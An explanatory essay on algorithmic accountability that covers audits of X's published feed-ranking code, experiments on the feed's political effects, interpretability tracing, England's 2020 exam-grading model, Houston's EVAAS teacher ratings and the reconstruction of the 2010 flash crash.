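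They found 13 places where running code depended on something X had withheld. The gaps included the ranking model, the 30 weights (all set to zero in the public copy) and Grok's instructions for deciding whether a post is "slop" or "low quality". X has since published weights for the rewritten system, which would fill one of the most important gaps if X is now running that system.

Bekavac and Mayer chose the older repository partly because X's help pages still refer to it. A reader who followed those pages would have spent weeks on code that X has apparently replaced.

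Checking whether code was reachable also proved necessary. X had left parts of the 2023 system in place, and 36 settings in them looked like further gaps, but the feed no longer used the software they belonged to. Without this check, an auditor could have accused X of running a filter against competitors' links that it had disconnected.

X's treatment of paying subscribers shows how the readable part of the system has shrunk. In 2023 the code multiplied the scores of authors who had bought a blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Anyone could find this rule and object to it, but an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute warned that doubling a score does not double a post's audience, and that only the company could measure the real effect. By September 2025 the explicit boost was gone, but the ranking model still received the author's checkmark status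 as an input. Readers of the code could no longer tell whether paying helped, or by how much.

X says the rewritten system has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". This may well improve the feed, but it also removes rules that people could identify. For this reason, Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, called the release "less transparent than one might initially assume".

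Some findings came from reading the code alone. In the September 2025 code, Grok can label posts as left, right or neutral. A comment in the code says the label doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing that contradicts it. But they also found that the system can log how many posts of each kind it has shown to each user, which people studying the feed from outside would be unlikely to think of checking. The logging is off by default, and outsiders can't tell whether X has turned it on.

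With the August release, X also began testing a tool for its users. According to Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, people who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file about how the system treated their account and posts. Antipov says the file contains summary statistics on labels that may have limited their visibility, and that X offered the trial to a random group of accounts at least a year old. This is closer to an explanation than anything in the code, because it concerns the user's own posts. But the woman in Leeds couldn't learn from a monthly summary why the software hid her photo. Under the DSA, European users should arguably have been getting this information all along, in a statement of reasons for each post.

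### What experiments found without the code

Researchers studying how the feed affects people have mostly run experiments rather than study the code. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) reports the largest of these. The experiment used a setting that lets users choose between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one showing only accounts they follow. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users to stay on the feed they were randomly assigned for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

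Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those randomly assigned to the algorithmic feed ended up more conservative on several questions than those who kept the chronological one. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party didn't change.

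Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, probably because they kept following the conservative activists the algorithm had introduced them to. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that differences the surveys didn't capture, between people who choose a chronological feed and those who don't, may also explain the result.

Some participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed. Conservative posts appeared about 20% more often and liberal ones 3% more often.

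*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, published by Piccardi and colleagues in 2025, reports an experiment with 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 American election campaign. For ten days, a browser extension moved posts expressing hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms up or down their X feeds. People who saw fewer of these posts warmed towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more of them cooled by a similar amount. Unlike the *Nature* study, which measures the effect of X's whole algorithm, this experiment measures the effect of one kind of post.

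The two teams didn't need X's permission, and they couldn't have obtained their results by reading code. The 2023 code had been public for months when the *Nature* experiment began, but nobody could have predicted from it that the feed would shift opinions about Ukraine.

The experiments, by contrast, can't show which component was responsible. One possible cause is the boost for paying subscribers, which would have spread conservative activists' posts further if those activists were more likely to pay for a checkmark in 2023. Testing this would require running the 2023 system on the same posts with the boost switched off, which only X could do. The results were also slow to arrive. *Nature* published the study online in February 2026, a month after X had released the code for a different ranking system.

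### Access for researchers

The DSA offers a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a regulator can obtain non-public data from a very large platform to study systemic risks, such as harm to elections or fundamental rights. Article 40(3) lets regulators demand that a platform explain how its recommender system works. Bekavac and Mayer note that the law neither mentions source code nor excludes it. They present their 13 gaps as a list of things to request, which is probably the most practical use of their audit. A researcher who has read the code can ask for the live value of a particular switch instead of "information about the algorithm".

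In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, none of which concerned ranking. The breaches involved researchers' access to data, X's register of advertisements, and the design of the blue checkmark, which suggests that X has verified an account when the owner has only paid. The Commission had published its preliminary findings on the checkmark in July 2024, so even this comparatively simple case took another 17 months to reach a fine.

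When a company grants access voluntarily, it chooses who gets it. According to Pensler, X's head of product told TechCrunch that some academics had looked at the ranking code before the August release, but did not name them.

### What a published model adds

Outsiders can put cases into a trained model and see what comes out, which they can't do with code alone. X's documentation for *Phoenix* explains how to do this with the small version. The download includes the trained network, about 537,000 sports posts from a six-hour period and an example of a user who has liked three of them. A reader can change the user's history, run the program again and see how the predicted likes and replies change.

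Running the real model could answer some questions that the code auditors could not. To find out how much a checkmark affected a post's score in 2025, Bekavac and Mayer would like scores for matched posts with the author's checkmark switched on and off. A computer could produce these for thousands of posts in minutes, and nobody would need to understand how the model works internally.

The published Phoenix is much smaller than the model X uses, and it is a snapshot, whereas the live model learns continuously from what users do. X trained the small model on the same stream of data, so it may have picked up similar tendencies, but a finding about it would only be a clue to how the live model behaves.

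Phoenix also contains unusually little that a person can read. It identifies each post and author by a code number, which it uses to look up a list of learned values. If the model had learned to score a particular politician's posts higher, that bias would presumably be stored in the politician's list as unlabelled numbers. Most readers would have no hope of finding it there, but they could still test for it by swapping authors and comparing scores.

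### Tracing a single output

Researchers have also developed ways to look inside neural networks. One of the most ambitious is the attribution graph, a diagram that shows which internal parts of a network contributed to a particular output, and how much.

The toy lender from the first section is small enough to trace by hand. Its first applicant scored 0.3 and needed more than 0.4. Tracing his three facts through the two intermediate values shows that his income added 1.5 to the score, his debt subtracted 1.3 and his time at his address added 0.1. The debt subtracted 0.8 by lowering A and another 0.5 by raising B. For the second applicant, B was zero, so debt did not affect the score through B. A trace therefore explains one decision, and the next decision may need a different trace.

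Large networks are harder to interpret because a single internal value usually plays a part in many unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic addressed this by training a second network to imitate parts of the first, using "features", units that tend to become active for one recognisable thing, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they calculated which features influenced which others, discarded the weak connections, and grouped and named the remaining features by hand.

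When researchers asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph of its internal features ran from Dallas to Texas to Austin. To check the graph, they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered Sacramento. This check is important because a graph can look plausible without showing how the model reached its answer.

The method gave the Anthropic team satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graph covered only part of what the model had done, and it described the imitation of the model more directly than the model itself. The company said at the time that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

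Suppose each trace takes three hours. Tracing a million decisions would take three million hours, or a year's work for 1,875 people. At $50 an hour, that would cost $150 million and produce about 250,000 satisfying accounts, or $600 for each one. X's 2025 system considered about 1,700 posts each time a user opened the app, so tracing the scores for a single visit would take one person more than three years.

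Later work has removed some of the obstacles. The 2025 graphs treated the model's attention, meaning which earlier words it drew on at each step, as given. Anthropic researchers extended the method to cover attention a few months later. In November 2025 OpenAI researchers reported training small models with most of their connections set to zero. The circuits responsible for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar quality, but such models need far more computing power. Tracing every decision would still be expensive with either advance.

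AI could cut the labour much further by doing the reading. Bekavac and Mayer used Anthropic's Claude models to find definitions and follow references through X's code, then verified every claim themselves. If software could interpret attribution graphs this way for a dollar each, interpreting a million would cost a million dollars, which a large platform could easily afford. Somebody would still have to check a sample of the interpretations, because an AI model can produce a plausible but wrong explanation as easily as a person can.

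But an overseer can work with far fewer than a million traces. An overseer can find out whether a feed favours paying users more quickly and reliably by changing one input and comparing the scores than by tracing. Simpler methods such as LIME and SHAP can also estimate how much each input mattered to a decision. Tracing is most useful when a test reveals something strange and nobody knows the cause. A thousand traces at three hours each would take two people about a year, which a well-funded auditor could manage.

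Even a perfect trace of how the software ranked a post would only describe the decision. It might show that the software ranked a photo of a flooded underpass low in a man's feed because he had ignored similar photos last winter, but X would still have to justify treating local flood warnings that way.

### The dispute over publication

People disagreed about publishing algorithms long before X published its code. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (2018), the Dutch philosopher Paul de Laat granted that openness might make operators more accountable, but weighed four objections. Publishing training data could expose people's private lives. People could use a published algorithm to cheat, and competitors could copy it. Publication might also add little accountability, because a complicated model is still hard to understand once published. De Laat concluded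 that for the time being only oversight bodies should have full access.

X published its feed-ranking code without releasing its users' behavioural data, which it should keep private. The code's open licence lets competitors reuse it, but the ranking formula is not much of a secret and is of limited use without the data. X's willingness to publish the code is some evidence that ranking code is a less valuable trade secret than companies tend to suggest.

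Cheating is a more serious worry, but the risk depends on what a company publishes. An author who knows that copied links carry a weight of 20 can ask readers to copy the link. But the weight applies to a prediction about each viewer, so the author would have to change many people's habits before it helped much. A spammer who knows a spam filter's exact threshold, however, can stay just below it. Bekavac and Mayer accept that platforms have good reason to withhold such thresholds, but add that outsiders can't tell which of X's omissions are justified in this way.

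Cofone and Strandburg (2026) take this point further in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. They treat organisations that make decisions about people as agents of the public, to varying degrees, with interests of their own. A lender with a crude or biased model has a strong reason to keep it secret, and can give the more respectable explanation that applicants would game it. Courts and regulators should therefore not accept that explanation on trust.

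They also define gaming narrowly, as strategic behaviour that wins people a good outcome they don't deserve. By that definition, an applicant who learns that debt counts heavily and pays some off isn't gaming. This removes much of the objection for credit, because a lender would like applicants to improve many of the things it measures.

They propose disclosure in stages. An operator would first reveal how often its system is wrong, in which direction and for which groups, none of which helps anyone cheat. If the errors were lopsided, with far more wrongful refusals for one group, for example, the operator would have to disclose more unless it could show why it shouldn't. It could also disclose different things to different audiences. This seems a better starting point than arguing over whether to publish everything or nothing.

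Publishing error rates works less well for a feed than for a loan, because a feed has no agreed right answer to measure errors against. Nobody can calculate how often X was wrong to show someone a football clip, for example. The proposal suits X's filters better. Most posts either are spam or aren't, so X could publish how often its spam label is wrong in Slovak and in English without revealing how the filter works.

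Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, in *Reclaiming Transparency* (2023), also object to treating secrecy as inherent to the technology. They argue that much of it comes from commercial and legal choices, and that lawmakers are also making a choice when they defer to those choices in regulating AI. X's history supports their argument. The ranking weights were secret in July 2026 and public in August, though the technology had not become easier to understand.

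Others doubt that publication achieves much even when nothing prevents it. In *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued that seeing inside a system is not the same as understanding it or having power over it, and that an organisation can hide things by releasing too much. They would rather people examine how software, staff and incentives work together than look inside the code. In *Transparent to Whom?* (2019), Jakko Kemper and Daan Kolkman argued that an algorithm can't be held to account without a critical audience, meaning people with the skill and motivation to question it.

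X's code has had some critical readers, but not many. Many of the people who wrote about the September 2025 code wanted more views, according to Bekavac and Mayer, whose own full audit appeared more than a year after the release. Vetted researchers under Article 40 would be a larger and better-equipped audience. They could receive live settings and test results that X has good reason to keep from spammers, which is close to the kind of disclosure Cofone and Strandburg have in mind.

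## England's 2020 exam grades and Houston's teacher ratings, where one score depended on others

X's ranking model scores each post separately, and the posts compete for places in the feed only afterwards. But when English students received their exam results in August 2020, each grade depended on who else was in the class. The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19, and Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, designed a statistical model to produce grades without them. Teachers ranked the students, software calculated the grades, and nobody looked at a student's work before the software lowered the grade the teacher had suggested.

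### From a ranking to a grade

For each student and subject, schools submitted the grade the student would most likely have achieved and the student's rank among everyone taking the subject at that school. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a technical report of more than 300 pages, describes how exam boards turned this information into results.

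Ofqual was unwilling to use the teachers' grades alone. Those grades would have raised the share of A* grades (the highest) from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9% at A level, the exams that most English university applicants take at 18. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how students would perform on a good day. Some schools were also more optimistic than others, so students with cautious teachers would have lost out. Ofqual trusted the teachers' rankings more, since research suggests that teachers are better at comparing students than at predicting their grades.

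The model therefore took the order of the students from their teachers, and used the school's past results to work out how many of each grade to give. The report follows an example school with 35 students in one subject. Over the previous three years, 42.7% of its students had got a B or better. This year's group had done better in their GCSEs, the exams English students take at 16. Nationally, 43.7% of students with GCSE results like theirs would get a B or better, against 38.3% of students with results like their predecessors'. The model added this difference to the school's past record, but counted only 89% of it, because it could match only 31 of the 35 students to their GCSE results:

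42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%

In a class of 35, 47.5% is 16.6 students, so 17 got a B or better. The same calculation gave eight students an A or A*, so those ranked 9th to 17th got a B.

The exam boards then adjusted the results nationally. The software gave every student an artificial mark, with 100 marks to a grade, to show how close they were to the next grade up or down. By the report's formula, the student in 17th place had about 401, just over the provisional boundary of 400 for a B. The boards moved the grade boundaries until results across the country matched a national prediction. If the boundary for a B had ended up at 405, that student would have got a C because of the results of students at other schools.

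The student ranked 35th failed. Four of the 89 students who had taken the subject at her school in the previous three years had failed, and the predicted grade distribution for her class included one fail. In a class this size, the grade her teacher had suggested did not affect her result.

Strong students at schools with weak records could also lose out. Suppose nobody at a school has got an A* in chemistry for three years, and this year's 30 students have slightly better GCSEs, which raises the predicted share of A* grades from 0 to 1%. That is only 0.3 of a student, so the best chemist in the class gets an A unless the national adjustment raises her grade to an A*.

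Past results are a poor guide to a class of four, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades for very small groups. It measured group size by the harmonic mean, an average closer to the smaller number, of this year's entry and the total entry over previous years. Below 5, the teachers' grades stood. Above 15, the model alone determined the grades, and in between Ofqual blended the two. A school with 6 students this year and 18 over the previous three had a harmonic mean of 9, so the teachers' grades got a weight of 60%.

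Keeping teachers' grades for small classes was statistically reasonable, but those grades were generous, so students in small classes did better. About 72% of the schools and colleges offering Latin had groups small enough to keep the teachers' grades, compared with 9% for maths. The share of Latin results at grade A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the statistical prediction, compared with 0.4 points for maths. From 2019 to 2020, the share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points at private schools and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Private schools tend to teach smaller groups, which probably explains much of the gap. Ofqual had considered marking down larger classes to cancel out the generosity, but decided this would be unfair to the students in them.

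The report's summary gives the reassuring figure that 96.4% of A-level grades were within one grade of the teacher's. A later table shows that 35.6% of the teachers' grades fell by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more. In total, 39.1% fell, or about 281,000 grades, and only 2.2% rose.

Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 data. In classes of ten or more, the model predicted more than 90% of students' grades to within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But a student can lose a university place over one grade, and Ofqual assumed in the test that schools would rank everyone correctly. Ofqual also found no evidence of bias by sex, ethnicity or social background. It checked for bias by comparing the gaps between groups with those of earlier years, a test that a model carrying forward each school's past results is likely to pass.

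### One appeal in a class of ten

As a simpler example of an appeal, suppose ten students take history at a school whose past results give it two As, three Bs and five Cs. The teacher ranks Ben second and Chloe third. Chloe appeals, shows that the teacher overlooked an essay, and moves up one place.

| Place | Grade | Before the appeal | After the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Amina | Amina |
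| 2 | A | Ben | Chloe |
| 3 | B | Chloe | Ben |
| 4–5 | B | Two others | The same two |
| 6–10 | C | Five others | The same five |

If Chloe's appeal succeeds, Ben loses his A, just as another child could lose a place if the popular school admits the girl whose distance it measured wrongly. Ben may not have known about the appeal. A fair procedure would let him take part, but then the appeal becomes a hearing about which of them is the better historian. If Ben then appeals and wins, Chloe goes back to her original grade, because only two of the ten students can have an A, however good everyone's evidence is.

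Explanations become less useful too. The accurate counterfactual explanation of Chloe's original grade is that she would have got an A if her teacher had ranked her above Ben. This gives her nothing to work on, and it reveals Ben's place in the ranking, which the school should keep private. It also doesn't reflect the standard of her work in history, because all ten students would have got the same grades if they had written much better essays but stayed in the same order.

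If the school gives Chloe an A and lets Ben keep his, 30% of the class has an A instead of 20%. If every school did this, results would move back towards the inflated grades Ofqual wanted to avoid.

Ofqual did protect classmates in this way from one group, private candidates, who enter an exam through a school that may not have taught them. It had heard concerns that schools would rank these candidates low to protect their own students. The model therefore graded the class without them, then placed each one in the ranking with a grade that fitted those of the students ranked next to them, so a private candidate could not lower anyone else's grade.

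An appeal against the pattern of grades works differently from an appeal against the ranking. If the school shows that the exam board left a good year out of its records, and that the school should have been allotted three As, three Bs and four Cs, Chloe gets an A and the student in sixth place moves up from a C to a B. Neither student could have found the mistake in their own file. Ofqual's original rules let schools appeal over such data errors, but did not let students challenge their teachers' rankings.

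### Four days in August

Ofqual consulted publicly on the outline of the model in April 2020, months before the results. Ofqual (2025) told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that 89% of respondents agreed with the overall aims and that 54% thought it fairest to emphasise schools' past results, adjusted for their students' ability. Students and parents were more cautious than schools, and some respondents worried about schools that were improving. Ofqual left such improvement out of the model because few schools had shown a consistent trend. An official briefing paper of 30 April listed "widespread dissatisfaction" with the grades among the risks.

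Some people with relevant experience objected before the results came out. Jon Coles, who runs a large group of schools, told the Covid inquiry he had warned the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, that nobody could model the grades accurately and that trying to would be seriously unfair to hundreds of thousands of young people. Coles said Williamson replied that Coles might be right but it was too late. Williamson said he did not recall this, according to the education magazine Tes. But he admitted to the inquiry that he had known some students would not get the grades they deserved, according to the BBC's *Boris Johnson 'chose NHS over children', ex-minister tells Covid inquiry*.

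Scotland had also standardised its teachers' grades, and it released its results first. A Labour Party statement in Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a file of released emails, cites an analysis which found that Scotland's model had marked down children from disadvantaged backgrounds at more than twice the rate of their better-off peers. On 11 August Scotland's education secretary withdrew all the downgraded results. That evening, according to Tes' *Revealed how summer exams grading fiasco unfolded*, Ofqual's board held an emergency meeting about a government plan for a "triple lock", which would let English students accept the calculated grade, appeal to receive their mock exam result, or sit an exam in the autumn.

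English students got their A-level results on 13 August, the same day Ofqual published its full method, but the rules for appeals were still unsettled. On the afternoon of 15 August, Ofqual issued eight criteria for using a mock result, then took them down and announced at 10.50 that night that its board was reviewing the policy, Whieldon reports in *Ofqual removes mock exam appeals policy just hours after publication*. According to Tes, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, later told MPs that Williamson had demanded the retraction only hours after his office had agreed to the statement.

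Individual appeals would have worked poorly. If students had disputed only a tenth of the lowered grades, exam boards would have had 28,000 cases to decide while universities were filling their places. Schools also set and mark their own mock exams, so appeals based on mock results would have brought back the differences between schools that Ofqual had designed the model to remove.

On 17 August the authorities gave up on the calculated grades, so Ofqual withdrew its guidance on appeals, including a *Letter to Heads of Centre* (2020) that it had updated six days earlier. Each student received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The correction reached everyone whose grade had fallen, whether or not they had complained. Chloe could also get an A without Ben losing his, because the number of As was no longer fixed.

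This is the strongest case so far for disclosure, but it is hard to say how much the technical report contributed. Students could tell without it that something had gone wrong, because data protection law gave them access to the grades their teachers had suggested, and they could compare those with their final grades without understanding any statistics. The April briefing had treated this access as a risk because it might put pressure on teachers. The report showed students and their supporters how common the problem was and where it came from. Anyone could use it to calculate the 39.1% figure, or to compare private schools with colleges, on the day the results came out.

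Other circumstances also helped the students. Hundreds of thousands of grades came out on one morning, when many students were waiting to hear about university, so people with the same grievance found each other immediately. Many were old enough to protest, and their teachers knew the subject and the students. Scotland had just shown that a government could reverse its decision, and England could use the grades that schools had already submitted as a replacement. Someone who thinks X's feed has buried their posts has almost none of these advantages.

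The teachers' grades were a quick replacement but not an accurate one. Ofqual had good evidence that they were too high, and the BBC reports that using them led to a sharp rise in top marks. Students with strict teachers still had reason to feel cheated. Publication helped to end a bad system, but four days was too little time to design a better one.

Some people did have to answer for what happened. MPs questioned Taylor, and the chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned two days after an emergency meeting where the board discussed her possible departure in her absence, according to Tes' *Ofqual board discussed Collier’s exit in her absence* (2020). Five years later, people still disputed who was responsible. Williamson told the inquiry that Ofqual's leaders would have resigned if he had pushed them to use teachers' grades from the start. The former prime minister, Boris Johnson, said Ofqual's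 system had "plainly let down a lot of kids" but accepted responsibility himself, according to the BBC's *Scrapping exams was 'damaging', but Johnson insists 'no way round it'*.

### Houston's secret scores

Teachers in Houston, Texas, had a similar problem with interdependent scores, but they could not see how their scores were calculated. From 2011 to 2015 the Houston Independent School District rated many teachers partly on how much their students' test scores had improved. A private company, SAS, produced the ratings with a statistical model called EVAAS. The teachers' union and several teachers sued the district in 2014. Judge Stephen Smith described how the system worked in the federal court's *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017).

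In outline, EVAAS compared the progress of a teacher's students with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. If the students made 3 points less progress than average and the standard error was 1.5, the teacher's score was −2. A score below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. The teachers' expert witness pointed out that −1.99 and −2.01 are not meaningfully different, although they fall into different categories.

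The district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and made low scores a reason for not renewing a contract. Between 20% and 25% of these teachers left in each of the three years from 2011 to 2014. The district said it did not dismiss people on the scores alone, but Smith found evidence that it had. Four teachers had received letters that cited poor student progress or low value-added scores as the reason for ending their contracts.

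SAS treated its code as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still could not reproduce the results.

Even a teacher who found a mistake could not expect a prompt correction. The district explained in a list of frequently asked questions that it could not recalculate one teacher's score separately. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change every other teacher's report.

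That can happen when a model scores people against an average. Suppose the classes of five teachers improve by 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 points, so the average is 5. If the district corrects the 2 to a 7, the average rises to 6, and the teacher whose class improved by 5 goes from average to a point below average. With thousands of teachers, one correction would normally move the others' scores very little, but a very small change could be enough to alter the rating of someone at −1.99.

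Smith described the system's "house-of-cards fragility", in which "the accuracy of one score hinges upon the accuracy of all". A teacher could not check her own score without the data behind everyone else's.

The legal question was whether this denied teachers due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state takes away something such as a job. The district argued that it had given teachers general descriptions of the method and lists of the students whose results counted towards their scores. Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs after drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, and an appeals court had ruled that a description of the laboratory's methods did not make up for losing the chance to test the samples. Smith thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because drug testing is an established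 procedure, while experts were still arguing about whether models like EVAAS work.

The district also objected that the constitution does not entitle teachers to reproduce a score to the last decimal place. Smith replied that the district itself used scores with two decimal places, and that a difference of 0.01 could change a teacher's rating.

Smith concluded that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores, and refused the district's request to throw out the due process claim. The ruling let the claim go to trial but was not a final judgment against the district. Smith did not think SAS should have to publish its code. If a public body makes important decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

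The teachers lost their other claims. They had argued that it was irrational to use scores that were volatile and biased against teachers of certain kinds of classes, but Smith held that the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". He also rejected claims that the system was too vague and that it treated teachers unequally. For the due process claim, he counted a score as accurate if SAS had correctly applied its own method to the right data, whether or not that method identified good teachers. The court was therefore prepared to protect teachers against miscalculated scores, but not against a poor model.

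The two sides settled in October 2017, before trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of value-added scores they cannot independently test or challenge, according to the union's press release, reproduced in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017). The AFT, the national teachers' union, says the district also agreed to set up a panel that included teachers to advise on appraisals, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. The district had stopped using EVAAS the year before. The teachers had asked the court to stop the practice but had not claimed damages, so even a complete victory would not have compensated people who had already left.

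The Houston lawsuit took about three years, whereas the English grades lasted four days. Houston's teachers had no published method to criticise, and they received low ratings individually, with no second grade for comparison. But their case depended on a problem that publishing the method would not have solved. An English student who understood all 300 pages of Ofqual's report still could not recalculate her grade without her classmates' rankings and the national results. Even with SAS's code, a Houston teacher would likewise need the test records behind thousands of other scores, which are children's records. An independent examiner with access to all the data could check the calculation without disclosing the records, though nobody has tested whether that would satisfy the settlement.

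## Reconstructing what interacting machines did in the 2010 flash crash and a 2026 AI agent incident

Ofqual deliberately linked students' grades and explained how in a public technical report, but nobody designs the links between trading programs. Each firm writes its own program, keeps it secret and lets it react to the prices and orders that other firms' programs produce. When these interactions go badly wrong, investigators have to reconstruct them from event logs, which are time-stamped records of what each program did.

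### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within half an hour, in what became known as the flash crash. By the official account, it began when a mutual fund company that owned a lot of shares took an ordinary precaution against a fall in their price by setting out to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the company used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

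In a joint report, staff from two regulators reconstructed what followed. They worked for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees trading in shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The program starts selling. The buyers include high-frequency traders, firms whose software trades many times a second. |
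| 2:41 to 2:44 | These firms begin selling what they have bought, and the E-mini falls about 3%. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts but end up holding only about 200 more than before. The price falls another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's software pauses trading in the E-mini for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises. |
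| 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices. |

The fall spread from futures to shares because many firms buy one and sell the other whenever their prices drift apart. Many trading programs then stopped, as firms had set them to do if prices moved too sharply. With few real buyers left, some sell orders were matched with placeholder bids of a cent, which firms had never expected to honour. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was about 9% below the previous day's close.

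The exchanges cancelled all of those 20,000 trades. This was a fast systemic remedy, but they chose the 60% cut-off after the event. Someone whose shares had sold for 55% less than they were worth therefore didn't get them back, though they would have if the loss had been 61%.

### Why the program's rule did not predict the result

The selling program worked as intended. According to the joint report, the same company had taken more than five hours to make a sale of similar size earlier that year, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time. The sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes, which nobody could have predicted from the 9% rule alone.

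A simplified market shows why. Suppose that 10,000 contracts change hands every minute in ordinary business, and that the program sells 9% of the previous minute's total. If the buyers keep what they buy, the program needs 76 minutes to sell 75,000 contracts. But fast traders may pass each contract to one another several times before it reaches someone who wants to keep it. Every pass counts as trading volume, so the program responds by selling more:

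volume next minute = 10,000 + 0.09 × (1 + passes) × volume this minute

| Times each contract is passed on | Minutes to sell 75,000 | Contracts sold per minute by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 990 |
| 1 | 69 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 40 | 1,960 |
| 10 | 13 | 11,000 |

With 11 passes, the volume would grow faster and faster until the program ran out of contracts to sell. The program's code is the same in every row, but the number of passes depends on the other firms' programs and on how many buyers want to keep the contracts. There were few such buyers on 6 May because investors were already nervous about Greece's debts. Someone with every firm's code and every order could in principle have simulated the afternoon, but nobody had both.

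The example ignores the fact that real prices also moved, but research supports its main point. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), studied the futures exchange's transaction records and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. A regulator who had inspected and approved their software in April would have found it working the same way in May.

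### Five months to an explanation, and ten years of argument

The regulators' staffs published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash, according to a statement by the two agencies' chairs (SEC, 2010). The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the final report to 30 September, so the investigators needed 147 days to explain a sequence whose decisive part lasted 13 minutes. No single log covered the whole market, and piecing one together from the separate systems was slow and prone to error (SEC, *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails*, 2026).

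CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, replied to the report that the company's sale made up less than 9% of trading while it was going on, and that more than half of the sale took place while prices were rising again. Both statements are compatible with the report, which put the program's sales at about 35,000 contracts by the time of the five-second pause. But they show how hard it is to blame one participant. The sale may have been necessary for the crash, but it would have been harmless on most other afternoons.

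In April 2015 the American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, whom the report had never mentioned. He traded futures from his parents' house in west London and had used software for spoofing, which means placing orders you intend to cancel so that other traders believe many people want to sell. According to the charges, his fake orders on the day of the crash came to as much as $200 million and at times made up a fifth or more of all the visible orders to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and in January 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. Because he pleaded guilty, no trial tested whether he had helped cause the crash, and some economists who later examined the data doubted that he had.

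The authorities took almost five years to charge Sarao, although the exchange had his orders on file all along. An investigator who looks only at completed trades will miss a spoofer, because the important orders never became trades.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Less than three weeks after the 2010 flash crash, the SEC proposed a rule requiring a single log of market activity. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges reported the system fully in place in July 2024, 14 years after the crash that prompted it.

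The Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, tracks every order in American shares and listed options. Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to buy 10,000 shares. The broker reports receiving the order and sending 6,000 to one exchange and 4,000 to another. Each exchange reports the order it received, and then every change, cancellation and purchase. The CAT's software links these reports and gives them one order number. It also gives each customer a code, so a regulator can follow one customer across several brokers. Regulators can use the cancelled orders to look for spoofing. An older system, which the SEC still uses, holds only completed trades.

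The 2016 plan for the CAT assumed 58 billion records a day. In 2024 the system took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day. If all of these fell within normal trading hours, the rate would be 26 million a second, compared with the 245 a second that platforms file in the EU's moderation database. The SEC had expected the CAT to cost $55.8 million a year, but the original budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. According to the operator's figure, quoted by the SEC, cloud computing fees for 2024 were $135 million, which is less than a dollar per million events.

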